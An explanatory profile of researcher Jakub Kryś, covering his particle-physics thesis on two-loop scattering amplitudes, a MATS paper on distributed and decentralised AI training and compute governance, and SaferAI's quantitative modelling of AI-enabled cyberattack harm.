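# Jakub Kryś: from particle physics to AI risk modelling at SaferAI

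## Who is Jakub Kryś, and what did his physics research involve?

Jakub Kryś is a research scientist at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. He trained as a theoretical particle physicist and now researches AI governance and AI risk modelling. His doctorate, from Durham University in the United Kingdom, dealt with the mathematics that physicists use to predict the results of particle collisions.

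AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Risk modelling is more technical and can inform such rules. A risk model describes the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely or how large each step is. A flood risk model, for instance, might combine the chance that a river rises above a certain level, the chance that the defences then fail, and the cost of the resulting damage.

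The public record of Kryś's career is short:

- **July 2021 to July 2023:** Kryś and his collaborators release three research papers on particle collisions.
- **January 2024:** Kryś's Durham thesis carries this date.
- **July 2025:** Kryś's first AI governance paper comes out of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety and governance researchers with mentors. Its subject is decentralised training, in which many parties contribute the computers that train one AI model.
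- **By October 2025:** Kryś is working at SaferAI.
- **December 2025 and June 2026:** further papers on AI risk appear, including a SaferAI report on cyberattacks.

The October date comes from AI Safety Poland (2025), a community concerned with the risks of AI, which announced Kryś as the speaker for an online talk on 23 October. Its short biography of him mentions earlier work on adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make AI systems fail), compute governance (overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs) and whistleblowing policies. It gives no dates or employers for this work. The talk was the first in a new series and was meant for newcomers, with subjects ranging from deepfakes to the dangers of superintelligent systems.

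### The doctorate in Durham and Turin

Kryś did his doctorate at Durham's Institute for Particle Physics Phenomenology. Phenomenology in physics means turning a theory into predictions that experiments can check. In *Techniques for high-multiplicity scattering amplitudes and applications to precision collider physics*, Kryś (2024) places the research in the physics departments of both Durham and the University of Turin. He thanks his supervisor, Simon Badger, for guidance "stretching back to our time in Durham", and the other doctoral students in Turin, partly for explaining Italian grammar. Turin was probably Kryś's main base by mid-2021, since the papers from then on list it as his first address and Badger's only one.

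Kryś names four collaborators besides Badger: Simone Zoia, Bayu Hartanto, Ryan Moodie and Francesco Sarandrea. The first three also co-authored papers on which the thesis is based. The public sources consulted don't give Kryś's first degree or the doctorate's start date, but the research was under way by July 2021.

### Amplitudes and loops

At a collider such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, physicists fire two beams of particles at each other and count what comes out. Theorists predict those counts using scattering amplitudes, which are complex numbers assigned to each possible outcome of a collision. The square of an amplitude's size, combined with factors for the particles' energies and directions, gives the probability of that outcome. A mismatch between the predicted and measured rates could point to particles or forces missing from the Standard Model, the current theory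 of elementary particles. But a small mismatch means little if the prediction is less precise than the measurement.

Except in the simplest cases, nobody can calculate an amplitude exactly. Physicists build it up in powers of a number α, which measures the strength of the force involved. Leaving out an overall factor:

A = A₀ + αA₁ + α²A₂ + …

Each term comes from Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of the ways an interaction can happen. A₀ usually comes from diagrams without closed loops, and Kryś likens it to a back-of-the-envelope estimate. A₁ comes from diagrams with one loop and A₂ from diagrams with two. If α were 0.1, the one-loop term would carry a factor of 0.1 and the two-loop term a factor of 0.01, so very roughly, the two-loop term would start to matter when experiments reach one per cent precision.

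Each loop makes the calculation much harder. In a diagram without loops, conservation of momentum fixes the momentum of every particle. Every loop leaves one momentum free, and physicists have to sum over all its possible values, which means solving an integral. Many of these integrals are infinite, and the infinities have to cancel later.

Squaring the series above gives a correction of order α² with two parts, |A₁|² and a product of A₀ with the two-loop term A₂, so the correction is incomplete without A₂. Physicists call a prediction that includes the full correction "next-to-next-to-leading order". In *Two-loop leading-colour QCD helicity amplitudes for Higgs boson production*, Badger, Hartanto and colleagues (2021) argue that a large class of LHC collisions with two or three outgoing particles needs predictions of at least this order, because the volume of data is already testing the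 precision of the theory.

A two-loop amplitude is only one part of a prediction. Other physicists have to add the collisions that produce extra particles, model how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and track the resulting particles until they reach a detector. Kryś describes the thesis as "a small building block of the entire enterprise".

### The three calculations

Kryś states that chapters 3, 4 and 5 of the thesis are each based on one joint paper, and the subjects and section headings make it clear which paper goes with which chapter. All three papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

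The 2021 paper, by Badger, Hartanto, Kryś and Zoia, corresponds to chapter 3. It concerns collisions that produce a Higgs boson together with a bottom quark and its antiparticle. The rate of this process depends on how strongly the Higgs boson couples to the bottom quark. In the Standard Model that coupling is weak and the process is rare, but it is much more common in some rival theories, including versions of supersymmetry. The four physicists started from 749 two-loop diagrams for the version of the process with two gluons (the carriers of the strong force) and 264 for the version with another quark and antiquark. To make the calculation manageable, they treated the bottom quark as massless and used the "leading colour" approximation, which keeps only the terms that would dominate if the strong force had many charges instead of three.

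Chapter 4 matches a paper that the same four released in January 2022, *Two-loop leading colour helicity amplitudes for W±γ+j production at the LHC*. Badger, Hartanto and colleagues (2022) calculated for the first time the two-loop amplitudes for producing a W boson, a photon and a jet. The W boson carries the weak force, and a jet is a narrow spray of particles that a quark or gluon leaves behind. The process directly probes how W bosons couple to photons, which new physics could alter. They again used the leading colour approximation, and they left out the contribution in which an internal loop of quarks emits the photon, because it needs a harder kind of integral. The paper later appeared in the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, according to the reference list of *Monte Carlo Event Generators* (2025).

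Both processes were on a wishlist particle physicists keep of the calculations they most want improved. The results were also among the first two-loop calculations for five particles, one of which has mass.

For chapter 5, Kryś moved from the strong force to electromagnetism, and Moodie replaced Hartanto as a co-author. *Lepton-pair scattering with an off-shell and an on-shell photon* (Badger, Kryś and colleagues, 2023) covers the interaction of a pair of leptons (electrons, for example) with two photons. One photon is ordinary light. The other is "off-shell", meaning it exists only in passing, as when an electron and a muon, its heavier relative, exchange a photon as they scatter. The planned MUonE experiment will measure this scattering to a precision of ten parts per million, to help settle the theoretical value of the muon's magnetism. Experiments and two kinds of theoretical estimate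 disagreed on that value when the paper came out.

This third calculation was the easiest of the set. Badger and colleagues note that they could have extracted the answer from older results and that their newer methods were "not essential" here. They wanted a compact formula and a chance to show the methods to readers who did not know them. Zoia (2024), in *Lepton-Pair Scattering With an Off-Shell and an On-Shell Photon*, reported that McMule, a program for predicting such collisions, already included the formula, and that another group had published its own direct calculation shortly after Badger and colleagues did.

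### Calculating with remainders

All three papers use arithmetic over finite fields to address a practical problem. Computer programs list the diagrams and turn them into a very large number of integrals. Algebraic identities relate these integrals, so they can all be expressed in terms of a much smaller set of "master integrals". Working out how much of each master integral the amplitude contains means solving a huge system of equations whose entries are ratios of polynomials.

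The sum of two fractions a/b and c/d is (ad + bc)/bd, which is longer than either, and after thousands of such steps the expressions can become too large to handle. Most of this cancels in the end. As Zoia points out, the diagrams at the start and the formula at the end are both fairly compact. The intermediate formulas aren't needed, so physicists can calculate with numbers and work out the formula only at the end. But ordinary decimals would introduce rounding errors, and exact fractions would still grow.

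Arithmetic in a finite field avoids both problems. After every operation, it keeps only the remainder on division by a prime number, say 101, so no number exceeds 100. Fractions also become whole numbers. The fraction 1/3 is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 3, which is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. In the same way, 1/2 becomes 51. Their sum is 34 + 51 = 85, which matches 5/6, since 6 × 85 = 510 leaves a remainder of 5.

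Infinitely many fractions turn into 34, including 35/4 and 34 itself, so recovering 1/3 requires knowing that the numerator and denominator are small. Kryś gives the condition that both must be below the square root of half the prime, which for 101 is about 7. Multiplying 34 by each possible denominator from 1 to 7 and dividing by 101 leaves remainders of 34, 68, 1, 35, 69, 2 and 36, which are the possible numerators. A remainder close to 101 would represent a small negative number, but there are none. Only 1 and 2 are small enough, and they give 1/3 and 2/6, which are the same fraction.

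Real calculations use far larger primes, up to the biggest whole number a processor can handle in one step. With one prime of that size, physicists can recover fractions whose numerator and denominator are as large as about three billion. If the numbers in the fraction are larger, they repeat the calculation with other primes and combine the remainders.

They want a formula, and they get it by sampling. They pick values for the variables that describe the collision, run the whole chain of operations on remainders, and record the resulting number, then repeat this with other values. Just as two points determine a straight line, enough samples determine a more complicated function. The total computing time is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the time each one takes, and a crude fit would need far too many samples. Kryś gives the example of a function of six variables whose numerator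 has degree 30 and whose denominator has degree 10 (the degree is the highest combined power of the variables). Fitting it directly would mean solving for about two million unknowns at once.

Much of the group's effort therefore went into simplifying the functions before reconstructing them. Kryś presented this side of the Higgs calculation at a 2021 conference and wrote it up alone in *Recent progress for five-particle two-loop scattering amplitudes with an off-shell leg* (Kryś, 2022). In one part of the calculation, the largest functions began with degree 82 in the numerator and 81 in the denominator. Reconstructing only the functions that could not be built from others lowered these to 69 and 70. The group then guessed the factors of the denominators from the structure of the integrals and split what remained into simpler fractions, which left degrees of 24 and 16. At that point 10,326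 samples were enough.

Solving the integrals produces special functions related to the logarithm. The general set of these functions for this type of collision included 113 of the most complicated class. Kryś reports that only 23 independent combinations of those 113 appeared in the Higgs result, which made it much faster to evaluate.

Zoia credits the basic method to the physicist Peraro, who introduced it in 2016 and whose software, FiniteFlow, did the arithmetic for the lepton calculation. Kryś and his co-authors made the method work on particular processes and checked the answers. Because these were first calculations, there were no published answers to check against. In the W boson paper, Badger and colleagues compared their result with a separate computation that treated all six particles together, including those from the decay of the W boson. For the leptons, the group replaced a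 quantity describing the real photon's polarisation with the photon's momentum, which must make any correct amplitude vanish, and confirmed that theirs did.

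## How did Kryś move from physics to AI governance?

Kryś entered AI governance through at least two fellowships, MATS and a European policy programme called Talos. Both led to publications in the summer of 2025, about a year and a half after the date on his Durham thesis. No public source found for this period shows what he did in 2024 or why he left physics.

### The MATS fellowship

Kryś co-wrote *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) through the MATS programme (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). The paper is about AI models trained in many places at once. It doesn't specify which MATS cohort Kryś joined, but the dates suggest the winter of 2024–25. That cohort ran from 6 January to 14 March 2025, with an optional four-month extension, according to the call for applications, *Apply to MATS 7.0*. The paper cites web pages accessed in late April and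 early May, which would fit the extension.

MATS's page for Kryś's paper lists him and Yashvardhan Sharma as fellows. The third author, Janet Egan, was probably their mentor. Her MATS profile doesn't name Kryś, but it describes mentoring on computing power and geopolitics in which the fellow leads the project and Egan gives weekly feedback. Egan works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and was previously a director in the Australian prime minister's department.

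In the acknowledgements, Kryś thanks Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, for financial support. He doesn't say how much it gave or what the money was for.

### Governing AI through its computers

Egan had already co-written *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), one of the main papers on compute governance, and the MATS paper builds on it. The earlier paper describes how governments have begun to use computing power, or "compute", to influence AI, for example by funding domestic data centres and restricting where advanced chips can go.

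In slides for a talk on their paper, Kryś and colleagues say compute is useful for this purpose because it is detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. A large data centre is hard to hide, officials can count its chips, a seller can refuse to supply them, and few companies own enough of them to train a leading model. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and conceal.

All of this is easiest when a developer trains a model in one building. Until recently developers had little choice, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data during training, which required very fast connections between them. The MATS paper examines what happens to compute governance as that requirement weakens. It was presented as a spotlight talk at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference.

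### Distributed and decentralised training

Engineers used to call any training on several chips "distributed". Every leading language model now needs many chips, so Kryś and colleagues propose a narrower meaning. They use "distributed" for training that one organisation runs across several distant data centres, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator.

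Their example of distributed training is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Google also used several data centres for Gemini 1.5. The likely motive is electricity, since it can be easier to find enough power at several sites than at one. The largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Companies could link the sites with "dark fibre", unused optical cable already in the ground.

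The example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The startup Prime Intellect trained it on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. The slides describe the motives for such projects as mainly "ideological", such as support for open-source software and opposition to concentrated power. Even so, the paper estimates that startups in the field had raised about $145 million.

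INTELLECT-1 doesn't fully fit the definition. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and their slides mark "no central coordinating entity" as "to be achieved". The goal is a peer-to-peer network that anyone can join without approval, where members check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and training continues when some drop out. The paper's most serious concerns are about networks of this kind, which did not yet exist.

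### How to train over a slow connection

Both kinds of training usually rely on data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The groups then average their changes, traditionally after every step, to keep the copies identical.

The paper shows why that fails over the internet. Suppose a step takes 4 seconds of computing and synchronising the copies takes 60 seconds. The chips are then busy for only a small part of the time:

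4 / (4 + 60) = 6.25%

If the groups synchronise only once every 500 steps, they compute for 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, between exchanges:

2,000 / (2,000 + 60) ≈ 97%

Waiting that long would normally ruin the training, because the copies drift apart. DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, deals with this by using two optimisers (procedures for adjusting the parameters). One trains each copy separately, and the other uses the combined changes at each exchange to update the shared model.

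Real runs have been less efficient than the example. INTELLECT-1 computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It therefore spent about 84% of that time computing.

The 60 seconds is also optimistic for a large model. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed, a single exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Besides synchronising less often, developers would have to either send less data each time, for instance by rounding the numbers more coarsely or sending only the largest changes, or split the model between computers. Epoch AI expects a combination of these techniques to work for much larger models, although nobody had tested them all together at scale.

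High utilisation also doesn't show how much the model learns from each computation. Kryś and colleagues report early findings that DiLoCo-style methods match or beat ordinary training, and that they improve as models grow. Epoch AI points to a loss of efficiency that grows with the number of participants. Training with eight groups of chips instead of one took 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same result. If every further eightfold increase raised the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as a single data centre. That is a long extrapolation from a small experiment, but it matters for projects that hope to attract thousands of volunteers.

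Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may suit volunteers better. In the later stages of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program scores them before the model's parameters change. Volunteers can therefore generate attempts and send back only the text and scores. Kryś and colleagues note that one high-end Apple computer has enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

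Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 contributing computers by Epoch AI's count. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

### What it could mean for governance

According to the paper, distributed training will probably help the companies that already lead, because it frees them from the power limits of a single site. Decentralised training could instead spread advanced capabilities to many more people. It would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stopped doing so, because a community could then use it to train a replacement.

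The two kinds of training also differ in how easy they are to monitor. Epoch AI considers compute easy to track even when a company spreads it over several large data centres, as long as dedicated cables connect them. Thousands of small contributors on the public internet would be much harder to track. This supports using separate terms, since a regulator who treated both as "distributed" could overestimate how hard it is to oversee OpenAI or underestimate how hard it is to oversee a volunteer network. The same methods could also make it easier to evade rules that apply above a training compute threshold, and the paper calls for faster work on detecting this.

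Kryś and colleagues then consider whether anyone could shut down a dangerous model. Publishing a model's parameters already makes this harder, since nobody can recall the copies. But running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might train and run a model with no such place to intervene and nobody clearly accountable. The slides label this scenario "speculative". It would require models to be run, as well as trained, in a decentralised way, and startups were working on both.

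Kryś and colleagues argue that chips are no less important, because the new methods change where the chips can be but not how many training needs. Large companies can adopt any useful technique volunteers invent and apply it to far more hardware. They can also better afford very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, and suggest that the controls also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine. The abstract on the conference website uses the phrase "relevant and effective" for export controls, while the paper's own abstract uses only "remain relevant".

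The argument is most convincing as a claim about who will lead. Export controls can keep a country behind the frontier without stopping it from training a model that is dangerous in some narrower way. The paper also does not settle how capable a decentralised model would have to be to cause serious harm.

It also describes benefits of decentralisation. People and companies hold large amounts of data that they don't want to give to an AI developer, such as private conversations, car sensor readings and security camera footage. Decentralised methods could train a model on this data where it is stored, and only the changes to the model's parameters would be shared. DiLoCo works well when participants hold very different kinds of data, which would be normal in such a project. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending data across borders. Collectively owned models could keep a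 few companies from gaining too much economic and political power.

The authors "do not take a stance" on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

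### How far has decentralised training come?

The paper left to future work the important question of how much compute a decentralised project could gather. As a rough guide, it cited Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers and had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Epoch AI took up the question in December 2025, five months after the paper came out.

By then, the largest decentralised runs that trained a model from scratch had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI estimated that it would close in five and a half years.

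Whether the growth can continue depends on how many people contribute. In 100 days, a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin suggests that larger networks are possible, since it uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would have been enough to train a frontier model in 2025. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and Kryś and colleagues list how to make money from decentralised training as an open question in their slides. Epoch AI concluded that the growth could last another three to six years, but that decentralised projects were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

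This supports the paper's prediction that large companies will stay ahead. The startups' hopes look less realistic. The paper reported that they aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's survey, dated 29 December, lists no decentralised run close to the frontier. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Epoch AI is less reassuring about regulation. It expects decentralised models to trail the frontier by a modest margin, partly because chips and algorithms keep improving. Governments that enforce rules through large data centres would miss any model small enough for a volunteer network to train, and these networks can train increasingly large models. Because growth is so fast, figures from the end of 2025 will soon be out of date.

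### Whistleblowing and adversarial machine learning

AI Safety Poland's biography of Kryś mentions his work on whistleblowing policies. The only known product of that work is "Internal Warnings, Public Stakes", an August 2025 guest article on protecting AI whistleblowers in the European Union. Kryś wrote it for the newsletter of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies. AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy* records that the group gave him editorial feedback as part of the Talos Fellowship.

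Talos trains people for careers in European AI policy. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes an eight-week course, a week in Brussels and a placement of four to six months at a think tank or similar organisation. Participants also write a policy brief for publication, according to Effective Altruism's *Talos Fellowship*, so the article may have started as one of these briefs.

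Kryś's article was about a gap in whistleblower protection under the EU's AI Act, which was already coming into force. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that, according to the European Commission, EU whistleblower law would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the act before 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches. AIWI advised on its design, but nothing links the channel to Kryś's article.

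The work on adversarial machine learning is harder to trace, and a web search turned up no publication.

It is also unclear whether Talos led to Kryś's job at SaferAI. SaferAI has hosted at least one Talos fellow, Alejandro Tlaie, who worked on measuring cyber risks from language models, but no source says that Kryś joined through Talos.

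## How does SaferAI model cyber risk from AI, and what was Kryś's part?

Kryś probably joined SaferAI between July and October 2025. His July paper on decentralised training still listed MATS as his affiliation, and a web search found no SaferAI staff page giving a date. In December 2025, SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which Murray, Quarks and colleagues, including Kryś, estimate how much more economic damage cyberattacks could do when attackers use AI.

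### The team and Kryś's share of the work

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and is a technical expert for ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European standards. SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, listed him as chief executive in April 2025. An undated OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists him only as founder and board member, so he may have since stepped down as chief executive.

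SaferAI grades AI companies on how well they manage risk. In an earlier post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it reported that every company was still far from "strong" risk management (a grade above 4 out of 5). It also criticised the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for setting no acceptable level of risk and not estimating risk in numbers. The cyber report is SaferAI's attempt to show how such estimates could work.

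The cyber report builds on two companion papers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), led by Chloé Touzet, reviews how other dangerous industries model risk and calls risk modelling the cornerstone of risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It was led by Malcolm Murray, the cyber report's corresponding author and an affiliate of the research institute GovAI, with Steve Barrett as second author. Henry Papadatos worked on all three papers, as did Alejandro Tlaie Boria, the Talos fellow, who had moved to the think tank Pour Demain by the time the cyber report came out.

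Kryś is fifth of the cyber report's 20 authors and the only SaferAI author who appears on neither companion paper, perhaps because he arrived after his colleagues had designed the method and then helped to apply it. The report's acknowledgements don't describe each person's contribution. SaferAI later cited the report under Barrett's name instead of Murray's, so the order of the first few authors may differ between versions. The best evidence of Kryś's own involvement is an online discussion in which he answered a critic on the team's behalf, in some detail, about the statistics and the expert workshops.

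### From attackers to yearly harm

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on thresholds. The developer tests what a model can do and adds extra safeguards if the result is high enough. Murray and colleagues object that developers following such a policy don't measure the harm itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. Their six-step method follows an attack through to the victim's losses.

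The team first chose which attacks to model. It sorted them by attacker, target and method, removed unrealistic and duplicate combinations, and settled on nine scenarios after several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or information, to state agencies spying on governments. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so the nine can't show how much of all cybercrime AI makes worse.

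The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $20 million of harm. Now suppose AI raises the figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000. There are now 3,000 attempts and 240 successes, and the harm is $60 million. No factor has even doubled, but the total has tripled because the increases multiply:

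1.2 × 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3

The $20 million is the baseline risk, the harm when attackers use little or no AI. The uplift is the increase over that baseline.

The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage of an attack. The team divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 objectives, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage. Three stages with invented chances of 50%, 40% and 25% would give the 5% in the example, and raising only the last to 40% would give the 8%. Each chance assumes that the attacker has completed the previous stage. This simplifies real attacks, in which an attacker can partly succeed at one stage and have trouble later as a result, for instance because they left traces.

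In the third step, the team put numbers on the baseline. It used information from police, governments, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. An expert reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. The baseline is therefore uncertain even before AI's effect is included.

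### What does a test score mean for an attacker?

The fourth step is to connect the model to AI by finding measurements that might indicate how useful a system would be to an attacker. The researchers examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

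Murray and colleagues then compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and a version of OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks. The report's "state of the art" is therefore now more than a year old, but a user can partly correct for this by entering a newer system's scores to get an updated estimate of harm.

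There are no data on how much an attacker gains from an AI that can solve a particular puzzle, so in the fifth step the team asked experts. It used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their differences and then estimate again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each estimate, they had to imagine an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then give a best guess for one factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Each expert had to do this for ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and give reasons for all 50 estimates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, led the discussion between the two rounds.

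All this covered a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post SaferAI published after the three papers. For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five fictional professional backgrounds and the baseline figures, then having it reason through each task before giving estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

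The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The team turned each expert's range into a curve showing how likely that expert considered each value. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to show the spread of possible results. Each round uses only one expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

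### Where AI seemed to help

Expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and the estimates were significantly higher still for AI that could solve both benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase at the 2025 level, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and research their recipients. That explanation is plausible, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests whether AI can manipulate people, so this estimate's link to the evidence is among the weakest in the report.

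In the two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, which is statistical. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 90. Its average is 30 because of the long upper tail. If a simulated expert also considers 20 most likely but gives a range of only 15 to 25, the average drops to 20. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI would hinder anyone. The same effect lowered individual factors in three other scenarios.

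The team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to work out how much each factor contributed to the change. Since the factors multiply, each one's credit depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example where harm tripled, the higher probability of success would get about 43% of the credit, attempts and damage about 20% each, and the number of attackers 17%. No factor dominated across the nine real models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attempts would attract more police attention. AI also didn't consistently benefit either amateurs or skilled attackers more.

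In the scenario that human experts estimated, gaining higher permissions on a computer was a bigger obstacle for attackers without AI than moving to other machines in the network. With the AI of 2025, moving to other machines was the bigger obstacle. If this finding held up, a company could use it to decide which defences to strengthen first.

Estimated harm also rose much faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Experts may learn more about real attacks from BountyBench's real software flaws than from Cybench's puzzles. But the five tasks the team picked from BountyBench may simply have covered a wider range of difficulty.

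### Can language models stand in for experts?

At least eight of the nine sets of uplift estimates came from simulated experts, so the results depend heavily on how good those estimates are. The team could check this only for the small-company ransomware scenario, where it also had estimates from human experts. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

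The model multiplies its factors, so such gaps grow. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too small. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that the totals for the other scenarios may be systematically too low. This conclusion assumes the human experts were closer to the truth, which nobody can yet check.

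The simulated experts also made logical mistakes, sometimes giving a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told the imagined AI could do both. They were less uncertain about future AI than the human experts, perhaps because five personas of one language model differ less than five people do.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same number for every level of difficulty. The team tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The mean correlation was 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, so some experts seem to have accounted for the chance of being wrong much better than others.

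### The case for using numbers anyway

SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of reactor safety based on probabilities. WASH-1400 found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had feared. The study drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident that year began with faults of that kind. Regulators later set numerical safety limits, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor.

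In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and real losses don't change, the modellers know to look for a mistake. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk is much harder to test. Using numbers for each step also makes it clear where two experts disagree, for example about how many new attackers AI would attract, even if both might accept the same vague summary.

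SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents. Until it does, the nuclear precedent is a reason to keep working on the method, but not evidence that the current estimates are right.

A commenter named Fabien questioned the whole approach in the discussion under SaferAI's post. He suggested that experts would estimate total damage better if someone described the AI to them and asked for the total directly, because they could then allow for things the model leaves out. For instance, a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers, and heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. Fabien also didn't count agreement on narrow questions in the method's favour. He argued that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the model that connects the steps, and that the method makes this disagreement hard to see.

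Kryś replied that experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to reason about. With a broad question, each expert might picture a different scenario without anyone noticing. He cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but added that it might not apply here. He also argued that a single total can't show where the risk comes from, which someone choosing between defences needs to know.

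He also conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said some experts had complained that a task had little to do with the attack stage they were estimating. He agreed that the model can't capture how attackers and defenders react to each other. He had no good answer to the suggestion that letting experts picture different scenarios might be useful because it averages over many assumptions. The team would like to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones, but lacks the money and the experts' time.

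One of Fabien's objections is that SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent. In the invented baseline from earlier, each group makes 20 attempts with a 5% success rate, or one success on average, so 100 groups doing $200,000 of damage each cause $20 million of harm. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, 50 groups do $100,000 of damage each, and in the other, higher profits attract 150 groups that do $300,000 each. The averages are still 100 groups and $200,000, but the expected harm is $25 million, and SaferAI's models would miss the extra $5 million. Kryś said the team could model such links, but experts would have to estimate their strength too, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

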